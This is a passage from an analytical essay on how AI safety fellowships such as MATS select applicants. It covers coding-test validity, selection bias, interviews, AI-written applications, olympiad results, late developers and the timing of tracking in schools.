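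The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of someone influences every rating. Some fellows may instead be good at everything, but either way the four scores contain much less information than four independent judgements would.

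Fellows write a research plan during the programme, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts) and had almost no relationship with later publications. An admissions test that predicts mentors' ratings may therefore not predict research plan grades, and vice versa.

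People at MATS disagree about whether mentor ratings are rising. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores have all consistently increased, but the May analysis found average ratings stable at 7.2 to 7.5 out of ten in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. Mentors may be grading fellows against their peers, which would keep the average flat even if fellows were improving.

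Larger samples do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used data on 4,659 alumni of American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors who also do research. Grades, admission-test scores and other applicant measures did not predict who later did research or how much they did, even when comparing only the top and bottom fifths. But all of these people had already won a place on a selective programme, so the study, like MATS's, cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed.

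### How selection can hide a useful test

Range restriction alone does not explain MATS's results. The programme admitted about 8% to 13% of the people who took the coding test, but it did not choose them on coding scores alone. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between the coding score and the overall judgement that decided admission. With that correlation, coding scores would vary only 6% to 12% less among fellows than among applicants. A true validity of 0.40 would then be measured as about 0.36 or 0.38, still far above what MATS found.

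Selected-sample bias can be much more misleading. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are excellent programmers and 200 have excellent research ideas. The two strengths are unrelated, so 40 people have both. A programme admits the 360 people who have at least one. Of the excellent programmers admitted, 20% have excellent ideas, the same share as among all applicants, while everyone else admitted has excellent ideas because they could not have got in otherwise. Someone who studied only the people admitted would conclude that programming skill makes people worse at having ideas.

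MATS's detailed results look a lot like this. Fellows' coding scores correlated with mentors' ratings of their mission alignment at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. This may be because strong programmers could get in with weaker motivation, while weaker programmers needed something else to impress reviewers. That seems likelier than learning to code making people care less about AI safety. Studies finding that top adult performers were often unremarkable when young can suffer from the same bias.

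A more general version of the range restriction formula shows how large the effect could be. Let *a* be the correlation between the test and the overall judgement that decides admission, and let *b* be the correlation between that judgement and later performance. Then

r′ = (r − kab) / √((1 − ka²)(1 − kb²))

where *k* is 1 − *u*², and *u* now refers to the spread of the overall judgement. If a programme admits a tenth of its applicants, *k* is about 0.83. Suppose *a* is 0.45, in line with MATS's AUCs, and *b* is 0.5, the validity in the worked example of false positives and false negatives earlier. The table gives the results.

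| True validity of the test among applicants | Correlation among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |

A test with a modest validity of 0.2 would therefore show a correlation near zero among fellows, and a test with no validity would show a negative one. MATS's pooled correlation of −0.09 would correspond to a true validity of about 0.11, and its confidence interval would correspond to true validities from 0 to 0.23. If the admissions process as a whole predicted performance less well, there would be less bias to correct. With *b* at 0.3, the best estimate of the test's validity would be only about 0.03.

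These figures are rough because the formula assumes the data follow a bell curve and MATS used rank correlations. They also understate the test's validity compared with figures from hiring research, where researchers adjust for errors in performance ratings. With the adjustment that Sackett and colleagues applied to most methods, the estimate rises from 0.11 to about 0.15, and the top of the range to about 0.3. So the coding test was probably a weaker predictor than the average work sample, but MATS cannot conclude that it had no validity.

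### Whether to drop the coding test

MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The case for less weight is strong because higher coding scores were not associated with better ratings among people who had passed the rest of the process. Reviewers should therefore not use the score to choose between two otherwise strong candidates.

Dropping the test is harder to justify. Fellows with low coding scores got in because reviewers saw other strengths, so their ratings do not show how weak programmers without those strengths would have done. The results also combine streams that need different skills. Control and oversight streams give extra weight to software engineering when they choose fellows, so a coding test could be useful to them even if it is useless to a theory stream.

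MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* used data from the summer 2026 round to test whether adding coding scores to the composite score better predicted which finalists the streams would rank. Coding scores raised the AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of a research-taste test raised it by 0.05, which could also just about be chance. The coding test therefore added little to MATS's ability to predict mentors' preferences, though these preferences may not be a good guide to performance.

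MATS also had a rare chance to check its scores against an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, which the companies had designed independently of MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed the task. Their results correlated at 0.15 with their coding scores and at 0.05 with the composite score MATS uses to decide who reaches the final stage. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Still, if either measure helped here, it was more likely the coding test than the composite.

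The composite needs the same scrutiny as the coding test. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track, but most people with low composites never reached the streams, so the streams could not have ranked them. Among applicants who reached the final stage, the AUC was 0.68. MATS rightly treats this as the fairer figure, although it still measures agreement with the streams' choices. The analysis had no ratings of the summer 2026 fellows because their programme had just started.

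A reasonable compromise would be to keep a coding test with a low pass mark for streams whose fellows write a lot of code, and to ignore differences above that mark. With little extra effort, MATS could also better check whether the test predicts performance. For one round, it could hide the scores from everyone who makes admissions decisions, then compare them with the fellows' later ratings. A high coding score could then no longer directly make up for weaknesses elsewhere in an application, though some bias would remain because reviewers would still select on other signs of technical skill.

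### First impressions and interview scores

Experienced researchers also find it hard to predict who will do well. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes an account from an anonymous senior researcher who looked back on meetings with 60 junior people who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher scored each person out of ten, both for how promising they had seemed at the time and for how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, even though most scores fell between 5 and 8.

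How bad this is depends on how widely the scores varied, which the account does not give. If each set of scores had a standard deviation of 1, changes this large would mean the early and later scores were almost uncorrelated. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation would be about 0.6. The two people who later seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

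The researcher guessed the early scores years later, so these were not true repeated ratings. Knowing how someone's career turned out probably pulls such a guess towards the outcome, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate than these figures suggest. The researcher warned against taking the numbers too seriously, but they fit the evidence from hiring that unstructured conversations have low validity.

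Chan gives several reasons why assessments go wrong. Reviewers in the first round for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. A candidate in a coding interview may have solved a similar problem the week before. Beth Barnes, who ran an AI evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan she had probably missed the usual pass mark on a bootcamp's coding test. She attended anyway and found she was not much slower than people known for being good at coding. She also found it difficult to judge people even after long work trials, partly because their performance depended on how much attention she had given them.

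Scoring an interview does not guarantee that it will predict anything. Organisers of an introductory fellowship at Yale on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, compared interview scores with fellows' later engagement. After two years they had found no evidence that the scores predicted it. In some rounds they interviewed about 40 people for about 15 places, so range restriction could have hidden a real relationship. But in two spring rounds they interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them. If they had taken the top 15 on interview score, a true correlation of 0.40 would have fallen only to about 0.29. The groups were too small to rule out a correlation of that size, and engagement with a discussion course is not the same as research performance. The organisers later admitted everyone they interviewed in one round, which allows a much cleaner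 test.

The sensible response for a fellowship is to make its interviews more structured. Interviewers can agree on the questions and a scoring scale in advance, and score each answer before they discuss the candidate. This takes little extra effort, and structure is the main difference between the interviews that predict performance well in hiring studies and those that predict it poorly.

### AI-written answers and tests that AI can solve

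Most evidence on written applications dates from before applicants could ask a chatbot to write them. A thoughtful essay used to show that someone had at least read about the subject and could organise an argument. If AI can produce the same essay, reviewers learn much less from it.

Many applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round seem to have used AI in this way. MATS ran their answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI has written. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) as almost certainly AI-generated. It flagged about 7% to 12% of the writing samples, a third or more of the answers for the empirical track, and about half of those for technical governance. This is a particular problem for the governance track because governance researchers write for a living.

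Flags for AI-generated text were only weakly related to success. Streams ranked 9.7% of applicants whose explanation of how they ranked AI risks looked human-written, compared with 5.1% of those whose explanation looked AI-generated. MATS cannot tell whether reviewers marked down text that sounded like AI or the answers were worse. Detectors also make mistakes, and MATS notes that they may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to tidy their English. Rejecting people on a flag alone would therefore exclude some of the international applicants programmes are trying to reach. MATS suggests an explicit policy on AI use, which would at least save honest applicants from guessing what others are allowed to do.

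Cheating on tests may be more serious, because AI-assisted answers can score very well. About half of the finalists on the empirical track took a research-taste test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that these 24 averaged 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the 55 people in the top tier and 53.2 for the next tier. Streams ranked only three of the flagged applicants, so the flags seem to have worked in these cases.

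However, MATS knows only about the cheats it caught. If all 24 had gone undetected and reached the top tier, they would have made up 30% of it. A high score on an unsupervised test may therefore be less informative than a middling one, and the problem gets worse as AI improves. Cheating also affects validity studies. The coding scores of cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 came from an older test, and MATS counted known cheats as zero, but undetected cheats would have kept their high scores and made any real link between skill and performance look weaker.

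MATS responded partly by changing the tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding assessment of about 90 minutes that included an AI assistant. Candidates had to design ways of checking the quality of a language model's output. This is closer to the work that many fellows do, and it removes the advantage of secretly using AI. But it introduces new sources of error, since the applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant unhelpful. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, and an OpenAI safety stream still accepted them for autumn 2026.

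The same applicant had a 25-minute interview, which began with a presentation on a paper the interviewers had sent the day before and moved on to the applicant's research interests and an essay from the application. AI can help someone prepare a presentation, but the candidate still has to answer unexpected questions about it. Other programmes could do the same with written work by asking each finalist to explain one decision in their application, say what evidence would change their mind, and work through a variation on the problem. If every interviewer uses the same questions and scoring scale, this combines a work sample with a structured interview, two of the better methods in the hiring research.

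It is too early to know how well these new formats predict research performance. Sackett and colleagues note a similar lack of evidence on automatically scored essays and recorded video interviews. MATS now uses language models to score much of its application. Programmes that adopt such methods should keep the original answers as well as the scores, so that they can rescore the answers later and compare the results with how fellows performed.

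## Weighing olympiad results, early promise and late development

An olympiad medal is one of the few entries on a CV that an applicant cannot have produced with a chatbot, because contestants solve the problems in a supervised exam. But a medallist who applies for a fellowship at 28 took that exam about ten years earlier, so admissions staff have to decide how well the result still predicts research ability. They have to make the same judgement about other early successes, such as a doctorate finished young, and decide how much an unremarkable early record should count against applicants who have done well recently.

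### How olympiads choose their contestants

The five oldest international science olympiads cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics (mostly programming) and biology. About 1,800 students competed in them in 2022, usually after several rounds of selection in their own countries. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes how the United States chooses its mathematics team. Students who do well in the American Mathematics Competitions, which include the AMC 12, take a harder exam. The 500 best scorers in that exam enter a national olympiad, and the organisers use test results and training camps to choose a team of six. In 2007, about one in 17,000 of the students who took the AMC 12 could reach the team.

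The number of students who enter olympiads varies widely. About 18 million take part in Brazil's olympiad for public schools, while in some countries and subjects only small groups of enthusiasts compete.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve them. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum is 42. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

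A country can send at most six people to this final, so the seventh-best student in a large country never gets an international result, even if they would have beaten most of the competitors. Many other students never had a contest to enter. The absence of a medal is therefore much harder to interpret than a medal.

### What past contestants achieve

Agarwal and colleagues listed all 37,244 people who competed in the five olympiads between 1959 and 2022, then searched for them among the winners of 126 major awards in mathematics, science and engineering, including the Nobel Prizes and the Fields Medal. From 2010 to 2023, past contestants won 107 of 2,124 prizes, or 5%. Past contestants in the mathematical olympiad won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes.

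About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematical olympiad won a major prize, compared with an average of about one in 4,150 graduates of the ten leading universities in the study. Medallists were therefore more than 70 times as likely to win one. Caltech had the highest rate of the ten universities, one in 862, and medallists were about 15 times as likely to win a prize as its graduates. The comparison with Caltech is fairer because most of its students study science or engineering, whereas many graduates of Harvard or Oxford never intended to do research.

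The university figures also include students who enrolled as late as 2009, while the olympiad figures include no contestants after 2003. The younger graduates have had less time to win anything, but leaving them out would shrink the gap by at most about a fifth.

Medalists are therefore much more likely to win a major prize, but about 95% of prize winners never competed in an olympiad, partly because so few people do. Older winners also had fewer chances to compete. A scientist who won a prize at 60 in 2015 was 17 in 1972, when the informatics and biology olympiads did not exist and the others were small. Even in 1985, only about 345 students from 38 countries competed. Past contestants' share of prizes will probably rise as the larger recent cohorts grow older.

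The olympiads also differ greatly from one another:

| Olympiad | First held | Major prizes won by past contestants, 2010–23 | Top 100 scorers of 2000 who earned a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1959 | about 88 | 65% |
| Informatics | 1989 | 10 | 46% |
| Physics | 1967 | 9 | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1968 | 1 | 66% |
| Biology | 1990 | 0 | 48% |

(The prizes add up to slightly more than 107, presumably because someone competed in two subjects.)

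Mathematics dominates partly because the list contains so many mathematics prizes. Past contestants of the mathematical olympiad won 11 of their prizes in other fields, and so about 77 in mathematics. If those 77 are 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, the list includes about 610 mathematics prizes, more than a quarter of its total. Outside mathematics, past contestants of all the olympiads together won at most 31 of roughly 1,500 prizes, or about 2%. AI safety research is mostly not mathematics, so 2% may be a better guide than 12.6% to the share of its best researchers who will have competed in an olympiad.

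Top scorers in chemistry were as likely to earn a PhD as those in mathematics, so they did not all leave science, yet past chemistry contestants have won only one major prize. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that success in laboratory science may depend more on equipment and luck. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because past mathematics contestants win prizes in other sciences too. Mathematical problems may test something more general, or the mathematical olympiad may draw from a larger pool, since it needs only pen and paper. In biology, time could explain some of the gap, because the first contestants were only about 50 years old in 2023.

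None of this shows that olympiads make people better scientists. A medal could help someone get into a good university, or the training could teach useful skills, but people who reach the final were already exceptional. An earlier study of the mathematical olympiad by Agarwal and Gaule used regression discontinuity to compare contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. Those who narrowly won a better medal were no more likely to earn a PhD than those who narrowly missed it. This suggests that the colour of the medal has little effect by itself, though the comparison does not test whether competing helps. The cause matters less for admissions, because a medal can predict research ability without having produced it.

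Science prizes are also a narrow measure of achievement. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, both won bronze medals at olympiads. A fellowship's selectors would be glad to find people like them, whether or not they won a science prize.

### Why most elite adults were not elite juniors

A review in *Science* seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in fields such as science, sport, chess and classical music. They found that the best young performers and the best adults are "nearly 90%" different people, and concluded that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding people who will be the best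 in the world as adults.

The most thorough evidence covers Olympic sports. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later competed internationally as seniors. Of the international seniors, 28% had been international juniors. To combine these figures, let *p* be the share of elite juniors who became elite seniors, and *r* the share of elite seniors who had been elite juniors. The share of everyone in either group who belongs to both is

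Overlap = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1)

With *p* at 0.18 and *r* at 0.28, the overlap is about 12%, so 88% of the athletes were in only one group. Güllich and colleagues use an equivalent formula and report 13%. Rounding in *p* and *r* is enough to explain the difference.

This number is easy to misread. Sport for Life's title *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* is an example, since 82% of elite juniors did not become elite seniors. The measure can also be low when two groups share many members. If half of all elite juniors became elite seniors, and half of all elite seniors had been elite juniors, the overlap would be only a third, and the groups could be described as 67% different people.

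In chess, the review followed 77 children who had been in the world's top ten for players under 14. Only 26 players appeared in the senior top ten over the nine years the review covered, so most of the 77 could not have reached it, however well early results predicted later ones.

Güllich and colleagues accept that early success improves an athlete's chances. They report that the odds of reaching a senior international championship were 49 times as high for international juniors as for other young athletes. Together with the 18% and 28%, this is enough to reconstruct roughly what would happen to 100,000 young athletes:

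| | Became elite seniors | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite juniors | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| Other young athletes | 440 | 98,610 | 99,050 |
| Total | 611 | 99,389 | 100,000 |

An elite junior athlete has an 18% chance of becoming an elite senior, about 40 times the 0.44% chance for other athletes. But other athletes outnumber elite juniors by about 100 to one, so 72% of elite seniors were not elite juniors.

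A sports academy with 950 places that knows only how candidates performed as juniors should give every place to an elite junior. It would admit 171 future elite seniors, compared with about six if it chose at random. The review's data therefore do not support ignoring early performance. But the academy would still miss 440 of the 611 future elite seniors, which is a reason to look for further evidence.

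### The dispute over slow starters

The review also makes the stronger claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level tended to have done worse when young than those just below them. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates had lower citation rankings early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at 14 than those who reached only fourth to tenth, though their peak ratings were 48 points higher. World-class athletes had progressed more slowly as teenagers than athletes who were among the best only in their own country.

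If slow progress were a good sign in itself, a fellowship might prefer a late developer to someone who had always excelled. Several critics replied that the pattern could come from selected-sample bias, which also affects MATS's data on its fellows. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who wrote that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. Andrew Gelman's *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies* reproduces a post in which Alex Dimakis made a similar argument.

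Whether the critics are right depends on how people enter the elite group. If a study chooses people only for their adult performance, and performance follows a bell curve, the correlation with early performance becomes weaker but stays positive. To become negative, it needs something more, such as early success also helping people to get into the group. The general formula for range restriction given earlier shows how much help is necessary. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.3 in a whole field, and a study looks at the top 1% in professional standing, where

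Standing = adult performance + w × early performance

Both kinds of performance are in standard deviations, and *w* is the extra credit that people get for having been good early.

| Extra credit for early performance (*w*) | Correlation among the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.16 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 |

Even a little extra credit for early success reverses the relationship. Some extra credit seems likely in science, where a researcher who becomes known early may get a better post and more famous colleagues, and so be more likely to be nominated decades later. A researcher who started slowly would need stronger later work to join the same group.

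The criticism is weaker for chess, where the rankings depend only on results. But the chess comparison covers just 15 players in one group and 9 in the other. The review's example of a great player who seemed less remarkable when young, Viswanathan Anand, is also a poor one. As a reader of The Common Reader pointed out, he played for India's senior team at 15 and was national champion at 16.

In sport, the bias could come from who gives up. A teenager with poor results may lose their coach or academy place, and carry on only if they are improving unusually fast. The slow starters who remain at 25 would then be exceptional. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* (2026) tested the general argument with simulations and data on chess players and athletes over time. It found that selection alone can weaken or reverse the effect of early predictors, and that the results depend strongly on who stays in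 the sample and how narrowly a study defines the elite.

Güllich and colleagues had already argued that a negative relationship could not be explained by range restriction or by regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. They are right that range restriction on adult performance alone would not normally produce one. However, selected-sample bias can, and their argument does not answer that objection.

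Gelman later softened his criticism after a commenter objected that the review's descriptive results were accurate, but he still doubted its suggestion that the pattern reflects widespread, possibly universal, principles of development. This seems fair. Many Nobel laureates probably did start more slowly than other nominees, but this does not mean that a slow start helped them.

Even if the negative relationship were real, it would have little bearing on most fellowship applicants. Güllich and colleagues also summarised 235 samples of adults who were good but not world-class in their field, and in those samples people who performed better early also tended to perform better later. A programme choosing 120 fellows from 2,200 applicants is mostly comparing people like these, and rarely has to choose between someone who will become world-class and someone who will fall just short.

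### Gifted children and the laureates Terman missed

Psychologists have also followed children with high test scores into adulthood. In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known early study, which tracked 1,528 gifted Californian children (Space Daily, *In 1921, Lewis Terman began tracking 1,528 gifted California children for life*, 2026). None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, two boys whom Terman's team had passed over because their scores were too low, both won the prize in physics.

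This story shows that a high score on Terman's test was not necessary for great science. People often use it to argue that intelligence tests cannot identify great scientists, but it provides little evidence about whether the test predicted anything. Nobel Prizes are so rare that even an excellent predictor could miss every laureate in the state. Suppose one child in a million goes on to win one, and a high score makes a child 100 times as likely to do so. Terman's group would then contain 0.15 future laureates on average, and there would be about an 86% chance of finding none.

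The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who scored in the top 1% at about age 12. The Güllich review combined the study's data on 2,329 people with a separate dataset of 3.9 million, and reported that the top 1% of children and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties were 99% different people. Part of that difference comes from the unequal sizes of the two groups, which would have limited their overlap to 20% even if every gifted child had become a top earner. However, the overlap of around 1% is close to the 0.8% expected by chance, so the scores seem to have been poor predictors of high pay.

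Pay is a bad measure of scientific success, though, because a gifted child who was a junior academic at 35 would count as a failure. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) looked at other outcomes in the same long-running study and found that differences in scores within the top 1% at about age 13 predicted who would earn doctorates and patents and who would get tenure at leading universities. Childhood tests can therefore help predict research careers even when they miss many of the people who later excel.

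### When scientists do their best work

An applicant with no major success by 35 may still go on to do their most influential work. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) studied the publication records of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in several other fields in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They found that a scientist's highest-impact paper, measured by citations, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

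Scientists tend to produce their most influential work fairly early, mainly because they publish more papers then. Each paper has about the same chance of becoming a major result whether it is written early or late in a career, so a researcher who starts late but publishes steadily still has a fair chance with each one.

Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists differed in how well they turned a project's potential into an influential paper. They called this factor *Q*, and it stayed roughly constant over a career. This suggests that the general quality of someone's past papers predicts their future work better than their single biggest success, which owes more to luck. The study covered people with long publishing careers, so it does not show how many promising researchers left science early, or whether *Q* would be easy to estimate for a fellowship applicant with only two papers.

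The Güllich review also cites work by Liu and colleagues on "hot streaks", periods of several years in which someone produces a run of unusually influential work. Among more than 20,000 scientists, and among film directors and artists, these streaks tended to follow years of work across different subjects or styles. An applicant who has recently moved between fields may therefore look unfocused just before their best work begins. But most people who change subject never have a famous hot streak, so a varied CV is only a reason to look closely at the applicant's work.

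### Using early achievement in admissions

The reconstructed figures for athletes show why a fellowship should give a medal more weight than the lack of one. A young athlete chosen at random has a 0.61% chance of becoming an elite senior. That chance rises to 18%, about 30 times as high, if they are an elite junior, and falls only to 0.44% if they are not. The contrast is sharper for science prizes. Past olympiad contestants win only 5% of them, so knowing that someone never competed lowers their estimated chance of a prize by only about one-twentieth.

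A sensible rule is to give applicants with strong early achievement a closer look, without penalising those who lack it. For example, a physics medallist with no publications could go straight to a work sample, as could someone who had shown similar ability in another way, such as by writing widely used software or solving an open problem in their spare time. Reviewers should not give points for medals and then rank everyone on the total, because applicants who grew up without access to a contest would start behind.

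A medal should not be enough for an offer, however. Only one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics won a major prize in the period studied, and more than a third of top scorers did not earn a PhD. Many of them presumably did not want to become researchers, so selectors have to find out which applicants do.

Reviewers should also avoid counting the same ability several times. A medal may help a student get into a famous university, which may help them get an internship at a leading AI company. A reviewer who scores all three separately could give one exam taken at 17 more weight than two years of recent research. Once reviewers have read a good sample of an applicant's recent work, they probably learn little more from the medal.

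The evidence on late developers supports a similar approach. The review found that Nobel laureates in science had worked in more disciplines than winners of major national awards, by a little over half a standard deviation. It suggests that people who try several fields may find one that suits them better, learn to think more flexibly, or be less likely to burn out. But a scientist who spent years in another field may also have needed more ability to catch up, which would produce the same pattern.

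This evidence is too uncertain to justify giving applicants extra credit for a varied career, but it weakens the case for large penalties, such as the 40% that MATS took off the research scores of applicants with experience in distant fields. A programme could instead score the quality of these applicants' research in its original field, and use a work sample to test whether they can apply the same skills to AI.

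Recent progress is hard to measure because a growth score is the difference between two assessments and contains the errors of both. People who had an unlucky first result will appear to improve even if they haven't changed. Reviewers can reduce this problem by scoring only an applicant's latest work and using older work as context. If two applicants submit equally good projects, but one has been programming for a year and the other for eight, the newer programmer has probably learned faster and may have more room to improve over a 12-week fellowship.

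To help reviewers judge growth, an application form could ask for two pieces of work done at least a year apart, with dates and a short note on how much help the applicant had. The dates would matter more than the applicant's age, since someone may start learning a field at 19 or at 45. MATS could test this approach by having reviewers record how quickly each applicant seems to be improving before they make any decisions. It could later check whether these judgements help predict mentors' ratings beyond what the quality of the latest work already predicts. Until someone tests this, growth is best used to choose between candidates whose recent work is about equally good.

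## Deciding how early to commit people to a track

If some good researchers develop late, a programme has a reason to wait before deciding what each person should work on. But someone who spends months sampling research areas has less time to become good at one. Schools and universities face the same trade-off, and economists can compare the results because countries have handled it so differently.

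### Longer training or better information

Sorting people early gives them more specialised training, but sorting them later draws on better information about what suits them. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) uses a simple model of this trade-off. A student takes *N* courses in total, starting with *n* in each of *k* fields. Each course adds one unit of skill in its field and gives the student a rough idea of how well the field suits them. The student then takes all the remaining courses in the most promising field, finishing with *N* − (*k* − 1)*n* courses there.

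Malamud's simulations use 21 courses and two fields. Early choosers take two courses in each field before they specialise, and late choosers take six. The random error in what one course reveals has four times the variance of students' true suitability. With these numbers, the chance of picking the field that suits the student better is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(√(n / (n + 4))) / π

| | Early choice | Late choice |
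|---|---|---|
| Courses in each field before choosing | 2 | 6 |
| Total courses in the chosen field | 19 | 15 |
| Chance of picking the better field | 70% | 78% |

The late chooser gives up about a fifth of the specialised training to raise the chance of a good match from 70% to 78%. Malamud proves that the best time to specialise is later when suitability matters more to eventual pay, and earlier when trained skill matters more. Even the late chooser picks the wrong field 22% of the time, so how easily people can switch afterwards also matters.

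### How often early sorting goes wrong

After the Second World War, most English children took an exam called the 11-plus at the age of 10 or 11. Those who passed could go to an academic grammar school, and most of the rest went to a less academic secondary modern. *Admission to grammar schools* (Yates and Pidgeon, 1957) is the National Foundation for Educational Research's report on the selection process. Psychologists of the time estimated that the process placed about 90% of children correctly.

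This sounds better than it was, because about four-fifths of children failed. Imagine 100 children, 20 of whom are suited to the 20 grammar school places. If the exam misplaces ten children, five of the places go to the wrong children and five of the suitable children miss out, a false negative rate of 25%. A lottery would already put about 68 of the 100 children in the right kind of school.

Some areas still use the exam. FFT Education Datalab's *What does North Yorkshire tell us about how reliable the 11-plus* (2017) compares the scores of children who sat two tests. The correlation was high, at 0.89, but only 85 of the top 107 children on one test were also in the top 107 on the other. If the schools had 107 places, about a fifth of them would have gone to different children had the other test been used. In Kent, where children must reach a minimum mark on each of three short papers, 8%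 of those who pass are one mark away from failing.

John Gardner of Queen's University Belfast calculated that Northern Ireland's version of the test could have given the wrong grade to 12,500 of 17,600 pupils, according to the education magazine Tes. Only 18 marks out of 150 separated the six grades, while the normal statistical error was 20 marks. But a wrong grade does not always change which school a child attends, so fewer children would have ended up in the wrong school.

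These errors would occur even if children's abilities never changed, but abilities do change. Lohman and Korb (2006), in *Gifted Today but not Tomorrow*, report that most children who score in the top few percentiles in one school year lose that status within a year or two. They attribute this partly to measurement error and partly to differences in how fast children develop. It happens even when scores are fairly stable. If scores in two years correlate at 0.8 and follow a bell curve, only about 45% of the children in the top 3% in the first year will still be there in the second.

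The changes are larger over longer periods. PsyPost's *Most children identified as gifted at age 7* describes a British twin study in which most children with very high ability at seven no longer had it by adolescence. The study, *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children*, warns against identifying children early without following them up. Many of the children who lost that status presumably still did well, since even a drop from the top 3% to the top 6% counts as losing it. An early score can therefore help decide who gets extra teaching now, even if it is a poor basis for placing a child for the next eight years.

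### What happens when schools sort children later

The harm from these mistakes depends on how much a track changes a child's education and on whether the child can leave it. *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2006) compares countries that track children early with countries that keep them together. It measures how much the spread of test scores changed between primary and secondary school, so that permanent differences between countries cancel out. It uses eight pairs of tests, each covering at least 18 countries. Scores spread out more in the countries that tracked early, and the average did not rise.

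This is evidence against the idea that early tracking helps pupils overall, but it is not decisive. Other things may change between primary and secondary school in countries that track. Fabian Waldinger has argued that the results depend on which countries count as tracked. Pupils took the tests while still at school, so the scores do not measure any effect of tracking on their careers.

A school reform in Finland provides evidence on adults. Until the 1970s, children could apply at 11 for the schools that led to university. The others stayed in primary school until 15, then went to vocational school or started work. Between 1972 and 1977, the reform replaced this system with a common school and moved the choice of track to 16. Lapland changed first and Helsinki last, so economists could compare children of the same age under the old and new systems.

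Pekkarinen, Uusitalo and Kerr (2009), in *School tracking and intergenerational income mobility*, used the reform to study how closely men's incomes followed their fathers'. They estimated that it reduced the link, measured as an elasticity, by 0.069. If one father earned 10% more than another, the expected gap between their sons' incomes shrank by about 0.7 percentage points.

The true effect was probably smaller. Albanese, Heikkuri and Lombardi repeated the analysis in *Re-evaluating the effect of the Finnish comprehensive school reform on intergenerational mobility*, using data on the whole population instead of a 10% sample. The earlier method partly compared regions that were changing their schools with regions that had already changed them, which can distort the result if the reform's effect varied. A method that avoids this comparison gave a reduction of 0.022 to 0.030, less than half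 the original estimate.

Albanese and colleagues also found that the reform raised the share of women with a degree by two to three percentage points, with weaker evidence of a smaller rise for men. The gains were concentrated among people whose fathers had not completed secondary education. The researchers estimated each man's ability from his brothers' scores in an army reasoning test. Among men with less educated fathers, the gains tended to be larger for those with higher estimated ability. We would expect this if selection at 11 had been missing able boys from less educated families.

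The reform also gave children a common curriculum and new classmates, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from moving the choice to 16. The data on women are also less reliable, because women's education was already improving at different rates in different regions. Still, Pekkarinen (2014) reviewed the wider evidence in *School tracking and intergenerational social mobility* and found no sign that countries lose efficiency when they postpone tracking.

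### Why the first track mattered little in Germany

Early tracking seems harder to defend in Germany, which sorts children at about ten into three very different kinds of school. The high track prepares pupils for university, and the other two prepare them for apprenticeships. Only about 2% of pupils change track in a typical year before the age of 15.

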